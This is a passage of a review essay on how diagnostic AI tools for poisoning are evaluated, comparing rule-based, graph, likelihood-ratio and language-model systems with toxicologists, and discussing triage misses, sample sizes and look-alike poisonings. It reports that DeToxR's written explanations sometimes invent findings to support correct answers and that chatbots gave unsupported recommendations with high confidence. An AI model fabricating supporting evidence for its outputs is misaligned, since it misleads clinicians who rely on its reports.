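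*Diagnosis of Poisoning Using Probabilistic Logic Networks* (Chary, Boyer and Burns, 2021), a conference paper on the same program, nevertheless also concludes that Tak falls behind toxicologists on complicated cases. Health Exec reported the same in its coverage of the journal version, and Yong and colleagues repeated the claim in 2025. A misprinted kappa could explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, Tak is poor evidence that toxicologists do better than software on hard cases.

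The way the cases were built may account for much of the experts' own low score of 0.27. For example, a textbook cocaine case has agitation, large pupils, sweating, a fast heart rate and a high temperature. If delirium replaces the agitation and dry skin replaces the sweating, the five signs together fit anticholinergic poisoning better than cocaine, the intended answer.

On the hardest cases, Tak and the toxicologists also agreed with each other (0.33) slightly more than either agreed with the intended answer. By the same rough conversion, they gave the same diagnosis about 44% of the time. Two raters who are each right about 40% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would give the same diagnosis about 23% of the time. The misleading signs probably led Tak and the toxicologists towards the same answers. An evaluator who scored Tak only against the toxicologists' diagnoses would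 have slightly overestimated its accuracy, even after the study dropped the 18 cases on which the toxicologists could not agree.

Chary and colleagues argue that physicians come to trust an algorithm when it handles complex cases well and when they can follow its reasoning. They claim that physicians can follow Tak's reasoning, but not that it handles complex cases well. They suggest that a transparent program could take over parts of routine cases even if programs of this kind never do well on complex ones.

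This is a sensible division of labour, but it depends on the tool being very good at routine cases. Tak missed roughly one textbook case in nine, while the experts missed about one in a hundred. A physician would have to check every answer, which would cancel some of the time saved. Routine cases were also easier for Tak in the test than they would be in practice, because Tak's rules and the cases without misleading signs both follow the standard descriptions of the toxidromes, which real routine patients fit less closely.

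### Calls to poison centres

*ToxNet* (2022) reports a test on real cases from the poison centre at the Technical University of Munich. The model predicts the drug or drug group, which is harder than predicting a toxidrome. It uses the patient's symptoms and a few other details, such as age group, sex, how the poison entered the body and the day of the week.

The program has two branches. The literature branch turns the patient's symptoms into a row of ones and zeros, with a 1 for each symptom present. It then compares this row with one in the same format for each poison. The developers drew up the poison rows from a commercial reference database and the centre's own notes. During training, the branch learns how the symptoms in real calls correspond to those in the textbooks.

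The other branch is a graph, a network in which each patient is a point. Its links combine patients' symptoms and background details, so what happened to similar patients can inform the prediction for a new one. The branch learns how much weight to give each linked patient. ToxNet runs both branches side by side and combines their results.

ToxNet's developers used 8,995 cases for a pilot with 10 substances and 36,033 for a larger test with 28 classes. They drew these from the centre's database of 781,278 cases, a figure often mistakenly given as the size of ToxNet's training set. They divided each collection into ten parts and tested on each part in turn. Their main score was micro-F1, which equals ordinary accuracy when every patient has one poison and the program gives one answer.

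| Method | 10 substances | 28 classes |
|---|---|---|
| ToxNet | 66% | 27% |
| Graph branch alone | 63% | 15% |
| Literature branch alone | 47% | 21% |
| Standard neural network | 54% | 25% |
| Simple symptom matching | 20% | 5% |

Having two branches clearly helped with 28 classes, where the graph branch did badly by itself. But a standard neural network came within two percentage points of ToxNet there, so ToxNet's elaborate design improved the results little.

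Accuracy also varied widely between poisons. In the pilot, ToxNet's F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.91 for heroin and 0.90 for alcohol, but only 0.23 for acetaminophen and 0.21 for amlodipine, a blood-pressure drug. Patients may phone about acetaminophen before they develop symptoms, so it is hard to identify from symptoms.

#### Doctors and ToxNet on the same cases

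Ten doctors from the centre, ranging from trainees with at least six months' experience to fully trained toxicologists, also diagnosed some of the cases. All ten saw the same 25 cases in the pilot and the same 50 in the larger test. ToxNet got 15 of the 25 right, against 12 for the best two doctors. In the larger test it got 19 of the 50 right, against 13 for the best five.

Those totals mix easy and difficult cases, but *ToxNet* gives enough detail to separate them. In the pilot, ToxNet solved 15 cases, including eight that half of the doctors or fewer had solved. The other seven must have been cases that most doctors solved. It missed one case of that kind, an acetaminophen poisoning, so it solved seven of the eight easy cases and eight of the 17 difficult ones. In the larger test, it solved 19 cases, 12 of them difficult, so it solved seven of the eight easy cases and 12 of the 42 difficult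 ones.

| Test | Cases most doctors got right | All other cases |
|---|---|---|
| 10 substances | 7 of 8 (47% to nearly 100%) | 8 of 17 (23% to 72%) |
| 28 classes | 7 of 8 (47% to nearly 100%) | 12 of 42 (16% to 45%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, and they are wide. A tool that fails on half of all such cases could still get seven out of eight right by chance. The evidence for a difference between simple and hard cases is stronger in the larger test. If ToxNet had been equally good at both, chance would produce a gap that large in that direction about once in 300 tests, compared with about once in 15 for the pilot.

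ToxNet did well on the cases where doctors did well and usually failed on the others, although it still did better than the doctors on the cases that most of them missed. This advantage partly reflects how the cases were sorted, since the right-hand column contains only cases that most of the doctors missed, regardless of how ToxNet did on them.

The columns do not quite match simple and hard cases, either, because they depend on whether the doctors were right, not whether they agreed. If all ten had given the same wrong diagnosis, the case would be simple but would be in the right-hand column. Sorting the cases by agreement would require each doctor's diagnosis.

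Some cases probably had no findable answer. In the pilot, six of the 25 cases went unsolved by both the doctors and ToxNet. In the larger test, 15 of the 50 went unsolved according to the text, or 17 according to its list of poisons. Callers had often reported only one symptom, such as drowsiness, which isn't enough for a doctor or a program to tell which of several sedating drugs was taken.

The poison counted as correct was also simply the one the caller had named, without laboratory confirmation. The comparison with doctors is weakened further because the doctors saw only the extracted symptoms and details, not the whole case record, and couldn't ask follow-up questions as a toxicologist on the phone would.

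ToxNet's developers included only patients with a single poison, although most real poisonings are mixed. They describe the program as far from productive use and expect it to be useful only to the poison centre whose data trained it, not to hospital physicians.

#### A poison-centre model moved to another country

A simpler model from Florida has travelled better. Schipper, Dankel and colleagues (2012), in *A Knowledge-based Clinical Toxicology Consultant for Diagnosing Single Exposures*, calculated how strongly each sign points to each substance, using 30,152 cases from a Florida poison centre. The measure is a likelihood ratio:

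$$LR = \frac{\text{share of patients with this poison who have the sign}}{\text{share of all other patients who have the sign}}$$

If 60% of opioid patients had pinpoint pupils and 3% of all others did, the ratio would be 20. The program multiplies the ratios for all the patient's signs by the poison's share of past cases, then ranks the substances by the result. For a patient with abdominal pain, diarrhoea and dehydration, it ranked bacterial food poisoning first, with a score of 148.9, and mushrooms second, with 3.32.

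If the database had no case of a substance causing one of the patient's signs, that substance would get a ratio of zero, and multiplying by zero would remove it from the list permanently. Schipper and colleagues prevented this by adding 0.01 to each of the counts behind the ratio. They did not fix another problem, which is that multiplication treats signs as independent. Slow breathing and low blood oxygen therefore count as two separate clues to an opioid, although the first largely causes the second.

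Lerogeron and Schipper (2026) tested the model on 602 poisonings of moderate or greater severity from the poison centre in Lyon, after translating the French records into the Florida vocabulary. The right substance appeared in the top 10% of the list in 75.4% of cases, close to the Florida results, the best of which was 79.8%. Few diagnostic models are tested on patients from another country, so this is better evidence that a model works outside the country where it was developed than anything available for Tak or ToxNet.

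The score is easy to misread because the Florida program ranked between about 200 and 600 individual substances, so the top 10% was a list of roughly 20 to 60 names. Schipper and colleagues advise physicians to consider the top ten. A toxicologist might find even a longer list a useful reminder, but an emergency physician with minutes to act needs the possibilities narrowed to one or two classes of poison.

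The Lyon results also show that severity is different from difficulty. Accuracy was 87.0% for major poisonings and 57.6% for fatal ones. Schipper and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Florida. They suggested that sicker patients show more signs, which gives the model more information, but that as a patient dies, organs fail one after another and produce signs that have little to do with the particular poison. A hospital that used the tool only for mild cases, assuming they were simple, would be using it where it has the least information.

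Like ToxNet, the Florida model covers only poisonings by a single substance. It also assumes that a poisoning has occurred, so its output cannot include other diagnoses, such as a brain bleed.

Other poison-centre models have reached higher percentages on narrower questions. Yong and colleagues describe models that distinguish between eight drugs, built from 201,031 records in the US national poison database, with specificity from above 92% to 98%. Specificity is the share of patients not poisoned by a given drug for whom the model correctly rules out that drug. Picking one of the eight drugs at random would give a specificity of 87.5%, so these figures are less impressive than they look without the share of poisonings each model found.

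### Mixed overdoses with laboratory results

DeToxR, which shares some developers with ToxNet, is designed for the mixed overdoses that ToxNet leaves out. *Learning Diagnostic Reasoning for Decision Support in Toxicology* describes 870 patients treated at one Munich hospital between 2014 and 2022. Laboratory analysis showed which of 14 drug classes each patient had taken, with an average of 2.7 classes per patient. The model uses vital signs, symptoms, reported history and free-text notes to predict whether the patient took each class. This takes about nine seconds, fast enough for an emergency.

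The developers started from a small general-purpose language model, Qwen3 4B, and trained it by trial and error on half of the patients. For each patient the model wrote three answers, and the training made the better-scoring ones more likely in future. The score, or reward, had two parts, each worth up to one point. The first was the F1 for that patient:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

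Here $TP$ is the number of drug classes the model correctly named, $FP$ the number it named wrongly and $FN$ the number it missed. Suppose a patient took an opiate, a benzodiazepine and pregabalin, and the model answers "opiate, benzodiazepine, cocaine". It has two classes right, one wrong and one missing, so it earns 4/6, or 0.67. The second part rewarded the model for setting out its answer in the required format, including a written explanation, but not for the quality of that explanation.

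This reward gives every mistake the same penalty, whether the model misses fentanyl or cannabis, and whether it wrongly adds a drug or overlooks one. Those errors are far from equal for a physician deciding whether to give naloxone.

DeToxR had the best overall F1 on the patients held back for testing. F1 combines recall, the share of the drugs present that a method found, and precision, the share of the drugs it named that were present.

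| Method | F1 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying out the reported history | 48.8% | 36.1% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3 4B before training | 52.6% | 45.8% | 61.8% |
| Neural network without the free text | 57.6% | 47.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3 4B with conventional training | 58.9% | 52.3% | 67.3% |
| DeToxR | 63.7% | 63.9% | 63.5% |

Patients rarely claim to have taken drugs they did not take, but they leave many out. DeToxR found far more of the missing drugs, but it also named more drugs that patients had not taken. Larger open models did little better than copying out the history. One with about seven times as many parameters as Qwen3 4B scored 50.1%. The developers did not test the large commercial models.

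The developers also tried a different reward, the number of correctly named classes divided by the number of classes that were either named or present. Recall fell from 63.9% to 57.5%, which they take as a sign that the choice of reward matters. But for any one patient, the two rewards always rank a pair of answers in the same order. Some of the gap may come from variation between training runs, which they could have checked by training each version several times.

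#### One toxicologist, 25 patients

The developers asked one toxicologist to diagnose 25 patients chosen at random from the test set. DeToxR's micro-F1, which pools the drugs from all the patients, was 0.644, against 0.473 for the toxicologist. The published figures imply the following counts:

| | Drugs named | Present | Absent | Missed (of 61 present) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicologist | 32 | 22 | 10 | 39 |
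| DeToxR | 57 | 38 | 19 | 23 |

DeToxR identified 19 drugs that the toxicologist missed, while the toxicologist identified three that DeToxR missed. But DeToxR also wrongly named 15 drugs that the toxicologist correctly left out, while the toxicologist wrongly named six that DeToxR left out. DeToxR identified the full combination of drugs in six of the 25 patients, and the toxicologist did so in five.

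The toxicologist and the laboratory may have been answering different questions, since a toxicologist tends to think about which drugs explain the patient's condition, while the laboratory lists whatever is in the sample. The toxicologist's recall, 36.1%, happens to equal the recall from copying out the drugs named in the history across the whole test set. This would be expected if the toxicologist saw little reason to add drugs that nobody had mentioned.

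DeToxR had also trained on patients from the same hospital, where some drugs are very common. Benzodiazepines or similar sleeping tablets were found in 465 of the 870 patients, pregabalin in 384 and cannabis in 329. A program that answered "benzodiazepines, pregabalin and cannabis" for all 870 patients would have a micro-F1 of 0.475, about the same as the toxicologist's score on the 25 cases, so beating the toxicologist on this measure is not difficult. DeToxR scored much higher than that, so it learned more than which drugs are common in Munich.

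DeToxR's written explanations are less dependable than its answers. The developers found that the explanations sometimes include made-up findings in support of a correct prediction. In their published case, the patient had taken an opiate, pregabalin and a benzodiazepine or similar drug, and DeToxR correctly identified all three. Its explanation describes a lactate level of 1.4 as high, although that is normal in the usual units. It also lists a benzodiazepine as unlikely because none appears in the record, but then lists a closely related sleeping tablet as possible. The developers advise caution about showing these explanations to clinicians. This is a disadvantage compared with Tak, whose rules a physician can inspect.

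The list of classes matters even more for the physician on the night shift, because neither program's list includes insecticides. DeToxR's 14 classes cover recreational and sedating drugs, and ToxNet's 28 cover medicines, alcohol and recreational drugs. If an insecticide had poisoned the man with the damp shirt and the slow heart, neither program could have identified it, however accurate it was on its own classes. It would have suggested an opioid, a sedative or some other drug instead.

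### General-purpose language models

General-purpose language models have no fixed list of poisons, and recent ones score well on written cases. *Comparative Accuracy of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Complex Toxic Exposures* (Brown, Schwab and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such tools on 25 complex or rare poisonings that a panel of medical teachers had picked. Perplexity, Gemini and OpenEvidence each diagnosed 24 correctly, and the other four diagnosed 22 or 23.

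Twenty-five cases are too few to rank the tools by accuracy, because 24 correct answers are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 80% to nearly 100%, and 22 with one from 69% to 97%. Still, all seven did far better on "complex" cases than ToxNet did on ordinary phone calls, probably because the cases and the calls were difficult for largely different reasons. A rare poisoning is difficult for a physician who has never seen one, but a model trained on the medical literature may recognise it easily if the description includes the telling details. Teaching cases usually include those details, whereas a caller may say only that the patient is drowsy.

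Brown and colleagues did not report how physicians would have done on the same cases, or whether the tools gave the same diagnoses when asked again. They found that a good diagnosis could come with questionable advice. Gemini was among the three most accurate tools, but also one of two more prone to unsupported recommendations. GPT-4 sometimes gave specific doses or details of antidotes that a clinician would have to check.

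Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 write the first senior ward-round record for each of 256 real patients from a hospital in Hubei, China. Three emergency physicians scored the records without knowing whether a physician or a model had written them. For the current diagnosis, the hospital's own physicians averaged 4.86 out of 5, DeepSeek 4.69 and GPT-5.1 4.43. DeepSeek scored best on the list of alternative diagnoses, at 4.98. One of GPT-5.1's typical errors was to list the correct diagnosis among the alternatives and put a different one first.

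These scores are little evidence of how well the models would diagnose a new arrival. The models received notes that two other doctors had already written, so in most cases they probably only had to restate a diagnosis. All the patients had stayed in hospital for at least 48 hours and had a confirmed poisoning, so the study left out patients whose symptoms came from a brain bleed or an infection instead, which an emergency physician has to consider. The study does include 48 patients poisoned by pesticides, a group that the Munich programs lack. For these patients, DeepSeek's records scored about as well as the physicians', and GPT-5.1's scored lower.

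The reviewers also rated how much harm the errors in each record could do. They found potential for permanent harm or worse in eight of DeepSeek's records (3.1%), five of GPT-5.1's (2.0%) and two of the physicians' (0.8%). Chance could easily explain this difference. A standard chi-square test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.16, although Zhu and colleagues report the difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.02. The evidence for a difference in omissions is much stronger. The models left out about 1.5 relevant items per record, compared with 0.7 for the physicians.

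One case from Turkey resembles that of a physician without access to a specialist. Yong and colleagues describe a patient who became restless and confused and began to hallucinate two hours after drinking a herbal tea. No botanist was available, so the hospital used Gemini to identify a seed from the plant. Gemini identified it as *Datura stramonium*, which causes anticholinergic poisoning. Doctors successfully treated the patient based on that identification, and a botanist later confirmed it. The result is encouraging, but cases in which a chatbot names the wrong plant and doctors ignore it are unlikely to be published, so one published success doesn't show how often this works.

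### Stability on disputed patients

None of these studies measured whether a model's diagnosis stays the same on real patients about whom experts disagree. So the argument for relying on a tool because it is consistent on hard cases has no direct support from toxicology yet, although consistency should be the easiest part of the argument to test.

A fixed set of rules like Tak's should give the same answer whenever a physician enters the same five signs. Repeating the same input would therefore make it look perfectly consistent even on the hardest cases, where it matched the intended answer only about 41% of the time. A more informative test would record a sign differently, for example as "drowsy" instead of "sedated", and check whether the diagnosis stays the same. *ToxNet* criticises older rule-based programs for being very sensitive to variations in input, but reports no such test of its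 own program.

ToxNet's results have been described as stable, and its accuracy in the pilot varied by only about one percentage point across the ten parts of the data. But each part contained different patients, so the steady average does not show whether any one patient would get the same diagnosis from a version of ToxNet trained on a different sample of calls.

The language-model studies have similar gaps. Zhu and colleagues set DeepSeek to vary its wording less than usual, but ran each case only once, so they had no second answer to compare with the first. West and colleagues repeated their cases, but used five standard first-aid emergencies. The DeToxR study has real patients and laboratory results, but only one toxicologist, so it cannot show which patients experts would have disagreed about.

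The Munich poison centre already has much of what such a test would need. Ten doctors separately diagnosed the 25 shared cases in the pilot and the 50 in the larger test, so their answers would show which cases they disagreed on. The developers could retrain ToxNet on different samples of calls, run each version on those disputed cases from real callers and calculate a flip rate, the share of diagnoses that changed. To check whether the unchanged diagnoses were right, they would need better evidence of what the patient had taken than the caller's report.

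## Ruling out dangerous errors on simple cases

A diagnostic model that handles difficult cases may still fail on simple ones. A case counts as simple because human experts agree on it, and models sometimes fail at things people find easy. A physician who can recognise a rare poisoning can almost certainly recognise a heroin overdose, but a hospital that has tested a model only on difficult patients can't assume that it will manage the easy ones.

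### Cases that are easy for doctors and hard for models

*Prompt-dependent performance of multimodal AI model in oral diagnosis* (Hassanein, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with two specialists on 300 mouth lesions. Each case had a photograph and a short history, and a biopsy supplied the reference answer. Two senior clinicians graded the difficulty of each lesion before anyone looked at the results. The researchers prompted the model in three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to criticise its first answer and revise it.

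| Difficulty | Lesions | Specialists correct | Model correct, across the three prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 84 | 89% | 43% to 68% |
| Medium | 108 | 75% | 67% |
| High | 108 | 25% | 25% to 33% |

The model did clearly worse than the specialists only on the easy lesions. With the direct prompt, it did worse on easy lesions (43%) than on medium ones (67%). But its answers usually included the right diagnosis. With the step-by-step prompt, the model's three suggestions included the right diagnosis for all 84 easy lesions.

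These figures may rest on far fewer lesions than the study reports. Across all difficulty levels, the specialists beat the direct prompt by 12 percentage points, which would be about 36 of 300 lesions. The published p-value for that comparison is 0.34. A McNemar test, which counts only the lesions that one side got right and the other got wrong, gives the same value if the specialists alone were right on seven lesions and the model alone on three. A lead of four lesions is 12% of about 33, so the p-value is consistent with a study of about 33 lesions, perhaps nine of them easy. The result is still a good reason to check simple cases separately, but it doesn't reliably show how often models fail on them.

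In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Zhou and colleagues had already found a mismatch of this kind in language models. They graded questions in areas such as addition, anagrams and science by how hard people would find them. Larger and more heavily trained models solved more of the hard questions but still failed some easy ones, so users could not count on them at any level of difficulty. These models also avoided questions less often than earlier ones did, and more often gave a wrong answer instead.

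Those models are now several generations old, and current ones do much better on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without expertise, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related versions.

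Some of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with unrelated errors, will get four questions in a row right only 89% of the time. For one patient, the single-try figure matters more. But a hospital handles simple cases all year, and a model that is right 97% of the time would get three in every hundred wrong. Kelly and colleagues also found that the same five models could solve every family given several chances, which they attribute to inconsistency rather than missing ability. A tool that diagnoses a textbook overdose correctly once may therefore get it wrong the next time.

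The researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so error rates on ordinary easy questions should be lower. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

Other tests suggest that the gap between people and models is now much wider for pictures than for text. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops, while the best of six models, GPT-5.5, scored 10.6%. SimpleBench, a set of trick questions in text, used to show the same gap, but its makers have struck out the claim that ordinary people outperform every model they tested. A tool that identifies a pill or a plant from a photograph therefore faces a visual problem that a tool reading typed signs mostly avoids.

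Models can still fail unexpectedly on text questions when the topic is obscure. *When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) tested five French speakers with quiz questions from the topics where models had done best and worst. The people's scores fell gradually from beginner to expert questions. On the topics where the models did worst, they scored close to chance even on beginner questions, possibly because their training data contained little about those topics. A general-purpose model might similarly struggle with a typical case of poisoning by a pesticide or herbal remedy used in only one region, though local toxicologists would find it simple.

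### Missed emergencies in ChatGPT Health

In February 2026, Ramaswamy and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* the most prominent recent test of a medical chatbot on urgent cases. They tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health tool for the public, on triage, which means deciding how soon a patient needs care. The dangerous error is under-triage, or rating a patient as less urgent than they are.

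Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an account from the researchers' own institution, describes how they tested ChatGPT Health. The team wrote 60 scenarios across 21 specialties, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was, using guidelines from 56 medical societies. The researchers then ran every scenario under 16 conditions, for a total of 960 conversations. The conditions varied factors such as the patient's race, whether someone played down the symptoms and whether the patient had insurance. ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it under-triaged more than half of the cases that needed emergency care.

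It also recognised only 35% of the non-urgent cases, according to Pulse, a British publication for health professionals. OpenAI told Pulse that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that the company continually updates the model.

The exact under-triage rate, 51.6%, comes from very few cases. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) found only four scenarios in the released data for which the emergency department was the single acceptable answer. Two describe an asthma attack and two describe diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. In each pair, one scenario includes measurements such as blood results and the other gives only symptoms and history. Each scenario was tested under 16 conditions, which produced 64 answers in total, and 33 of them were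 not urgent enough.

Those 33 answers were ones in which ChatGPT Health under-triaged asthma (28 of 32 answers) or ketoacidosis (five of 32). The 51.6% does not include the strokes and allergic reactions, which it handled well.

It is also doubtful that the asthma scenarios were simple cases. The physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not agree that the patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. In the version without measurements, the patient could still speak in full sentences after four inhaler doses. If qualified physicians disagree about that patient, the case is hard, and ChatGPT Health's answer may have been defensible.

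#### The effect of the answer format

The original test resembled an exam. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. To see how much this mattered, Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the standard version of each scenario through six other models, changing the wording and the form of the answer. Two language models converted the free-text answers to the four-letter scale. These are the results for the four emergencies:

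| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the exam instructions | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | One letter | 21% |

Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage fell in the category "within 24 to 48 hours". Some of these answers were more cautious than their category. For the ketoacidosis scenario without measurements, the typical advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so much of this advice counted as a missed emergency.

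This criticism is limited because each format produced a new answer, so the comparison cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in how the judges scored it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also did not test ChatGPT Health itself. In a smaller experiment with their own asthma scenario, the format had the opposite effect. Three of five models chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, and in every run when they answered freely. The researchers have since dropped their earlier conclusion that natural conversation corrects triage errors.

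The question format barely affected the results for the asthma patient without measurements. The six models usually under-triaged this patient in every format, and ChatGPT Health did so in 15 of 16 answers.

#### Fifteen chatbots on psychiatric emergencies

Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026) found far fewer missed emergencies in a larger simulation, reported in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*. They wrote 112 psychiatric cases with the help of a language model, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%). As in the other test, every miss was a recommendation to seek care within 24 to 48 hours.

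The exam format cannot explain this much lower rate, because these chatbots also had to choose one of four levels and could not ask questions. When they were asked for a sentence of advice instead, and were not given the definitions of the levels, the rate was 3.8%.

The cases themselves probably explain more. The psychiatric messages were typically more than 500 words and contained every fact needed for the decision, and the language model that generated the cases had instructions to make the urgency clear from the facts. Two of the four emergencies in the ChatGPT Health test left out measurements. Weilnhammer and colleagues mention that on the same test, another tool, OpenEvidence, under-triaged 25% of the emergencies without measurements and none of the emergencies with measurements.

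The 16 conditions may also have contributed. Under the standard condition alone, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergencies, in line with the 17% for the other six models.

The psychiatric chatbots also erred mostly on the side of caution. In 763 of their 786 errors, they rated the patient as more urgent than the reference answer did. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies generally raised more false alarms, so they achieved part of their low miss rate by sending people to hospital unnecessarily.

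An emergency physician usually has a pulse, a breathing rate and a blood pressure to enter, so the results with measurements are more relevant to the night shift than the 51.6%. The mistakes in the psychiatric test are more worrying. The chatbots often wrote that the patient was deteriorating severely, but then justified waiting because a standard warning sign, such as suicidal intent, was absent. A poisoned patient can also be in great danger without the usual signs. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 missed emergencies, so a physician would have had no warning from that rating.

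### How many clean cases are enough

A test with no dangerous errors is reassuring only if it is large. Suppose a tool makes a dangerous error on a share $p$ of simple cases. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through $n$ of them without such an error is

$$(1-p)^n$$

The usual 95% limit is the largest error rate that would still give a clean test at least 5% of the time. To find it, set the expression equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

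$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln(0.05) \approx -3$$

When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Cases with no dangerous error | Error rate the test cannot exclude |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If Chary and colleagues divided Tak's 300 simulated patients evenly among the three levels of difficulty, even a perfect score on the easiest level would be consistent with a true error rate as high as 3%. Several of the psychiatric chatbots, including GPT-5.4, missed none of their 28 emergencies, so the rule gives an upper limit of about 11% on the miss rate of each. Weilnhammer and colleagues report 12% because they used a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance that the upper limit is too low.

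The acceptable error rate depends on how many patients the tool will be used on and how an error would affect them. A hospital that used a tool on 2,000 simple poisoning cases a year could have up to 60 dangerous errors at a 3% error rate, and up to two at 0.1%.

The rule assumes that each case is a separate piece of evidence. Evaluators can learn a lot about one asthma scenario from sixteen versions of it, but little about asthma in general. The 415 emergency answers in the psychiatric test came from only 28 cases. Treating the answers as independent would give a 95% interval for the miss rate of roughly 3.5% to 8%. The reported interval, which accounts for the repetition, is 1.8% to 15.9%.

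The cases also have to resemble the patients the tool will be used on. A hospital would learn almost nothing about insecticide poisoning from 3,000 textbook heroin overdoses, so the limit for insecticide poisoning would have to come from insecticide cases. If 3% of poisoned patients had taken an insecticide, a hospital would need about 10,000 poisoned patients to collect 300 such cases, and 300 cases can't support a limit below 1%. Pooling records from many poison centres would help. Evaluators could write cases instead, but the limit would then apply only to written cases.

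With one dangerous error in $n$ cases, the limit rises from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so showing a rate below 0.1% would take roughly 4,700 cases instead of 3,000. Good tools will often need the larger test, because even a tool with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of making no dangerous errors in 3,000 cases. Evaluators should fix the number of cases and the permitted number of errors in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding cases until the result looks acceptable.

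### Why average accuracy hides fatal errors

Average accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. Suppose two tools each diagnose 1,000 simple cases. The first makes 30 errors (97% accuracy), all of them confusions between opioids and sedatives in patients whose breathing the staff are already supporting. The second makes 10 errors (99% accuracy), each labelling an insecticide poisoning as an opioid overdose. If 1% of the first kind of error and 20% of the second caused serious harm, the first tool's errors would seriously harm 0.3 patients on average, and the second tool's errors would seriously harm two.

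The calculation behind this comparison is

$$\text{expected harm} = \sum_i m_i h_i$$

where $m_i$ is the number of errors of type $i$ and $h_i$ is the chance that such an error seriously harms the patient. The values of $h_i$ are usually uncertain, and physicians will disagree about them. But a plain accuracy score also makes an assumption about them, which is that they are all equal.

In the psychiatric test, higher overall accuracy did not always mean fewer missed emergencies. GPT-4o had the lowest overall accuracy of the 15 chatbots, at 42%, but missed no emergencies. Claude Sonnet 4 was right 62.5% of the time and missed two of 28. That difference in missed emergencies could easily be due to chance, but someone choosing a chatbot by overall accuracy would not have seen it.

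A low average error rate can also hide a higher rate among the sickest patients. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports on three more recent models' responses to respiratory cases. Each model gave 150 responses, 50 of them to high-risk cases.

| Model | Under-triage, all responses | Under-triage, high-risk responses |
|---|---|---|
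| ChatGPT-5.5 | 4.7% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9.3% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 13.3% | 22% |

Under-triage was well over one and a half times as common among high-risk responses as among all responses. This is partly because nobody can under-triage a patient who belongs in the lowest category. Adding mild cases to a test therefore lowers the under-triage rate without making the tool safer.

Studies define under-triage differently. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found rates from 2% to 17.2%, and suggests that the lowest was partly due to a stricter definition limited to harm. In another study it covers, a tool under-triaged 14 of 126 assessments, and none of the 14 involved life-threatening symptoms. That is encouraging, but by the rule of three, the true rate of life-threatening misses could still be as high as 2.4%.

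Before the test starts, toxicologists could list the errors in poisoning cases that count as dangerous, such as missing insecticide poisoning or recommending flumazenil for a coma of unknown cause. Evaluators would then report the number of dangerous errors for each class of poison, with an upper limit for each.

### Testing dangerous look-alikes

Dangerous errors are most likely when a serious poisoning resembles a milder or more familiar one. A random sample of simple cases will contain few such cases, so evaluators have to look for them deliberately.

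| The case looks like | It could also be | What would tell them apart | What the patient misses if nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opioid overdose | Insecticide poisoning | Sweat, saliva, fluid in the airways, slow heart | Atropine |
| Opioid overdose | Tablets that combine an opioid with paracetamol | Blood paracetamol level | Acetylcysteine |
| Drunkenness | Bleeding inside the skull | Signs of injury, a brain scan | Surgery |
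| A harmless overdose with no symptoms | Early paracetamol poisoning | Blood paracetamol level | Acetylcysteine |

A good way to test whether a tool can tell look-alike conditions apart is to write two versions of a case that differ only in the detail that matters. For example, one man has small pupils, slow breathing and dry skin, and the other has the same pupils and breathing but is sweating and drooling. The tool passes only if it gets both right. A tool that always answers "opioid" would fail every pair, and so would one that always warns of insecticide, even though it would never miss an insecticide poisoning.

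Evaluators should add a version of the case with no record of the patient's skin or secretions. The model should then ask about them or keep both diagnoses open. The original ChatGPT Health test did not allow questions, so the model could not get credit for asking. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend preparing answers to the model's likely questions and scoring its recommendation only after it has received those answers. When the physician has only minutes to act, evaluators should also limit the number of questions the model can ask.

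Paracetamol needs a different kind of test, because a tool that only matches signs to toxidromes may have no signs to match soon after an overdose. During the first day, a patient may feel well or have only nausea and vomiting. Liver damage develops over the next few days. The antidote, acetylcysteine, works best within about eight hours of the overdose, when the patient may still look healthy.

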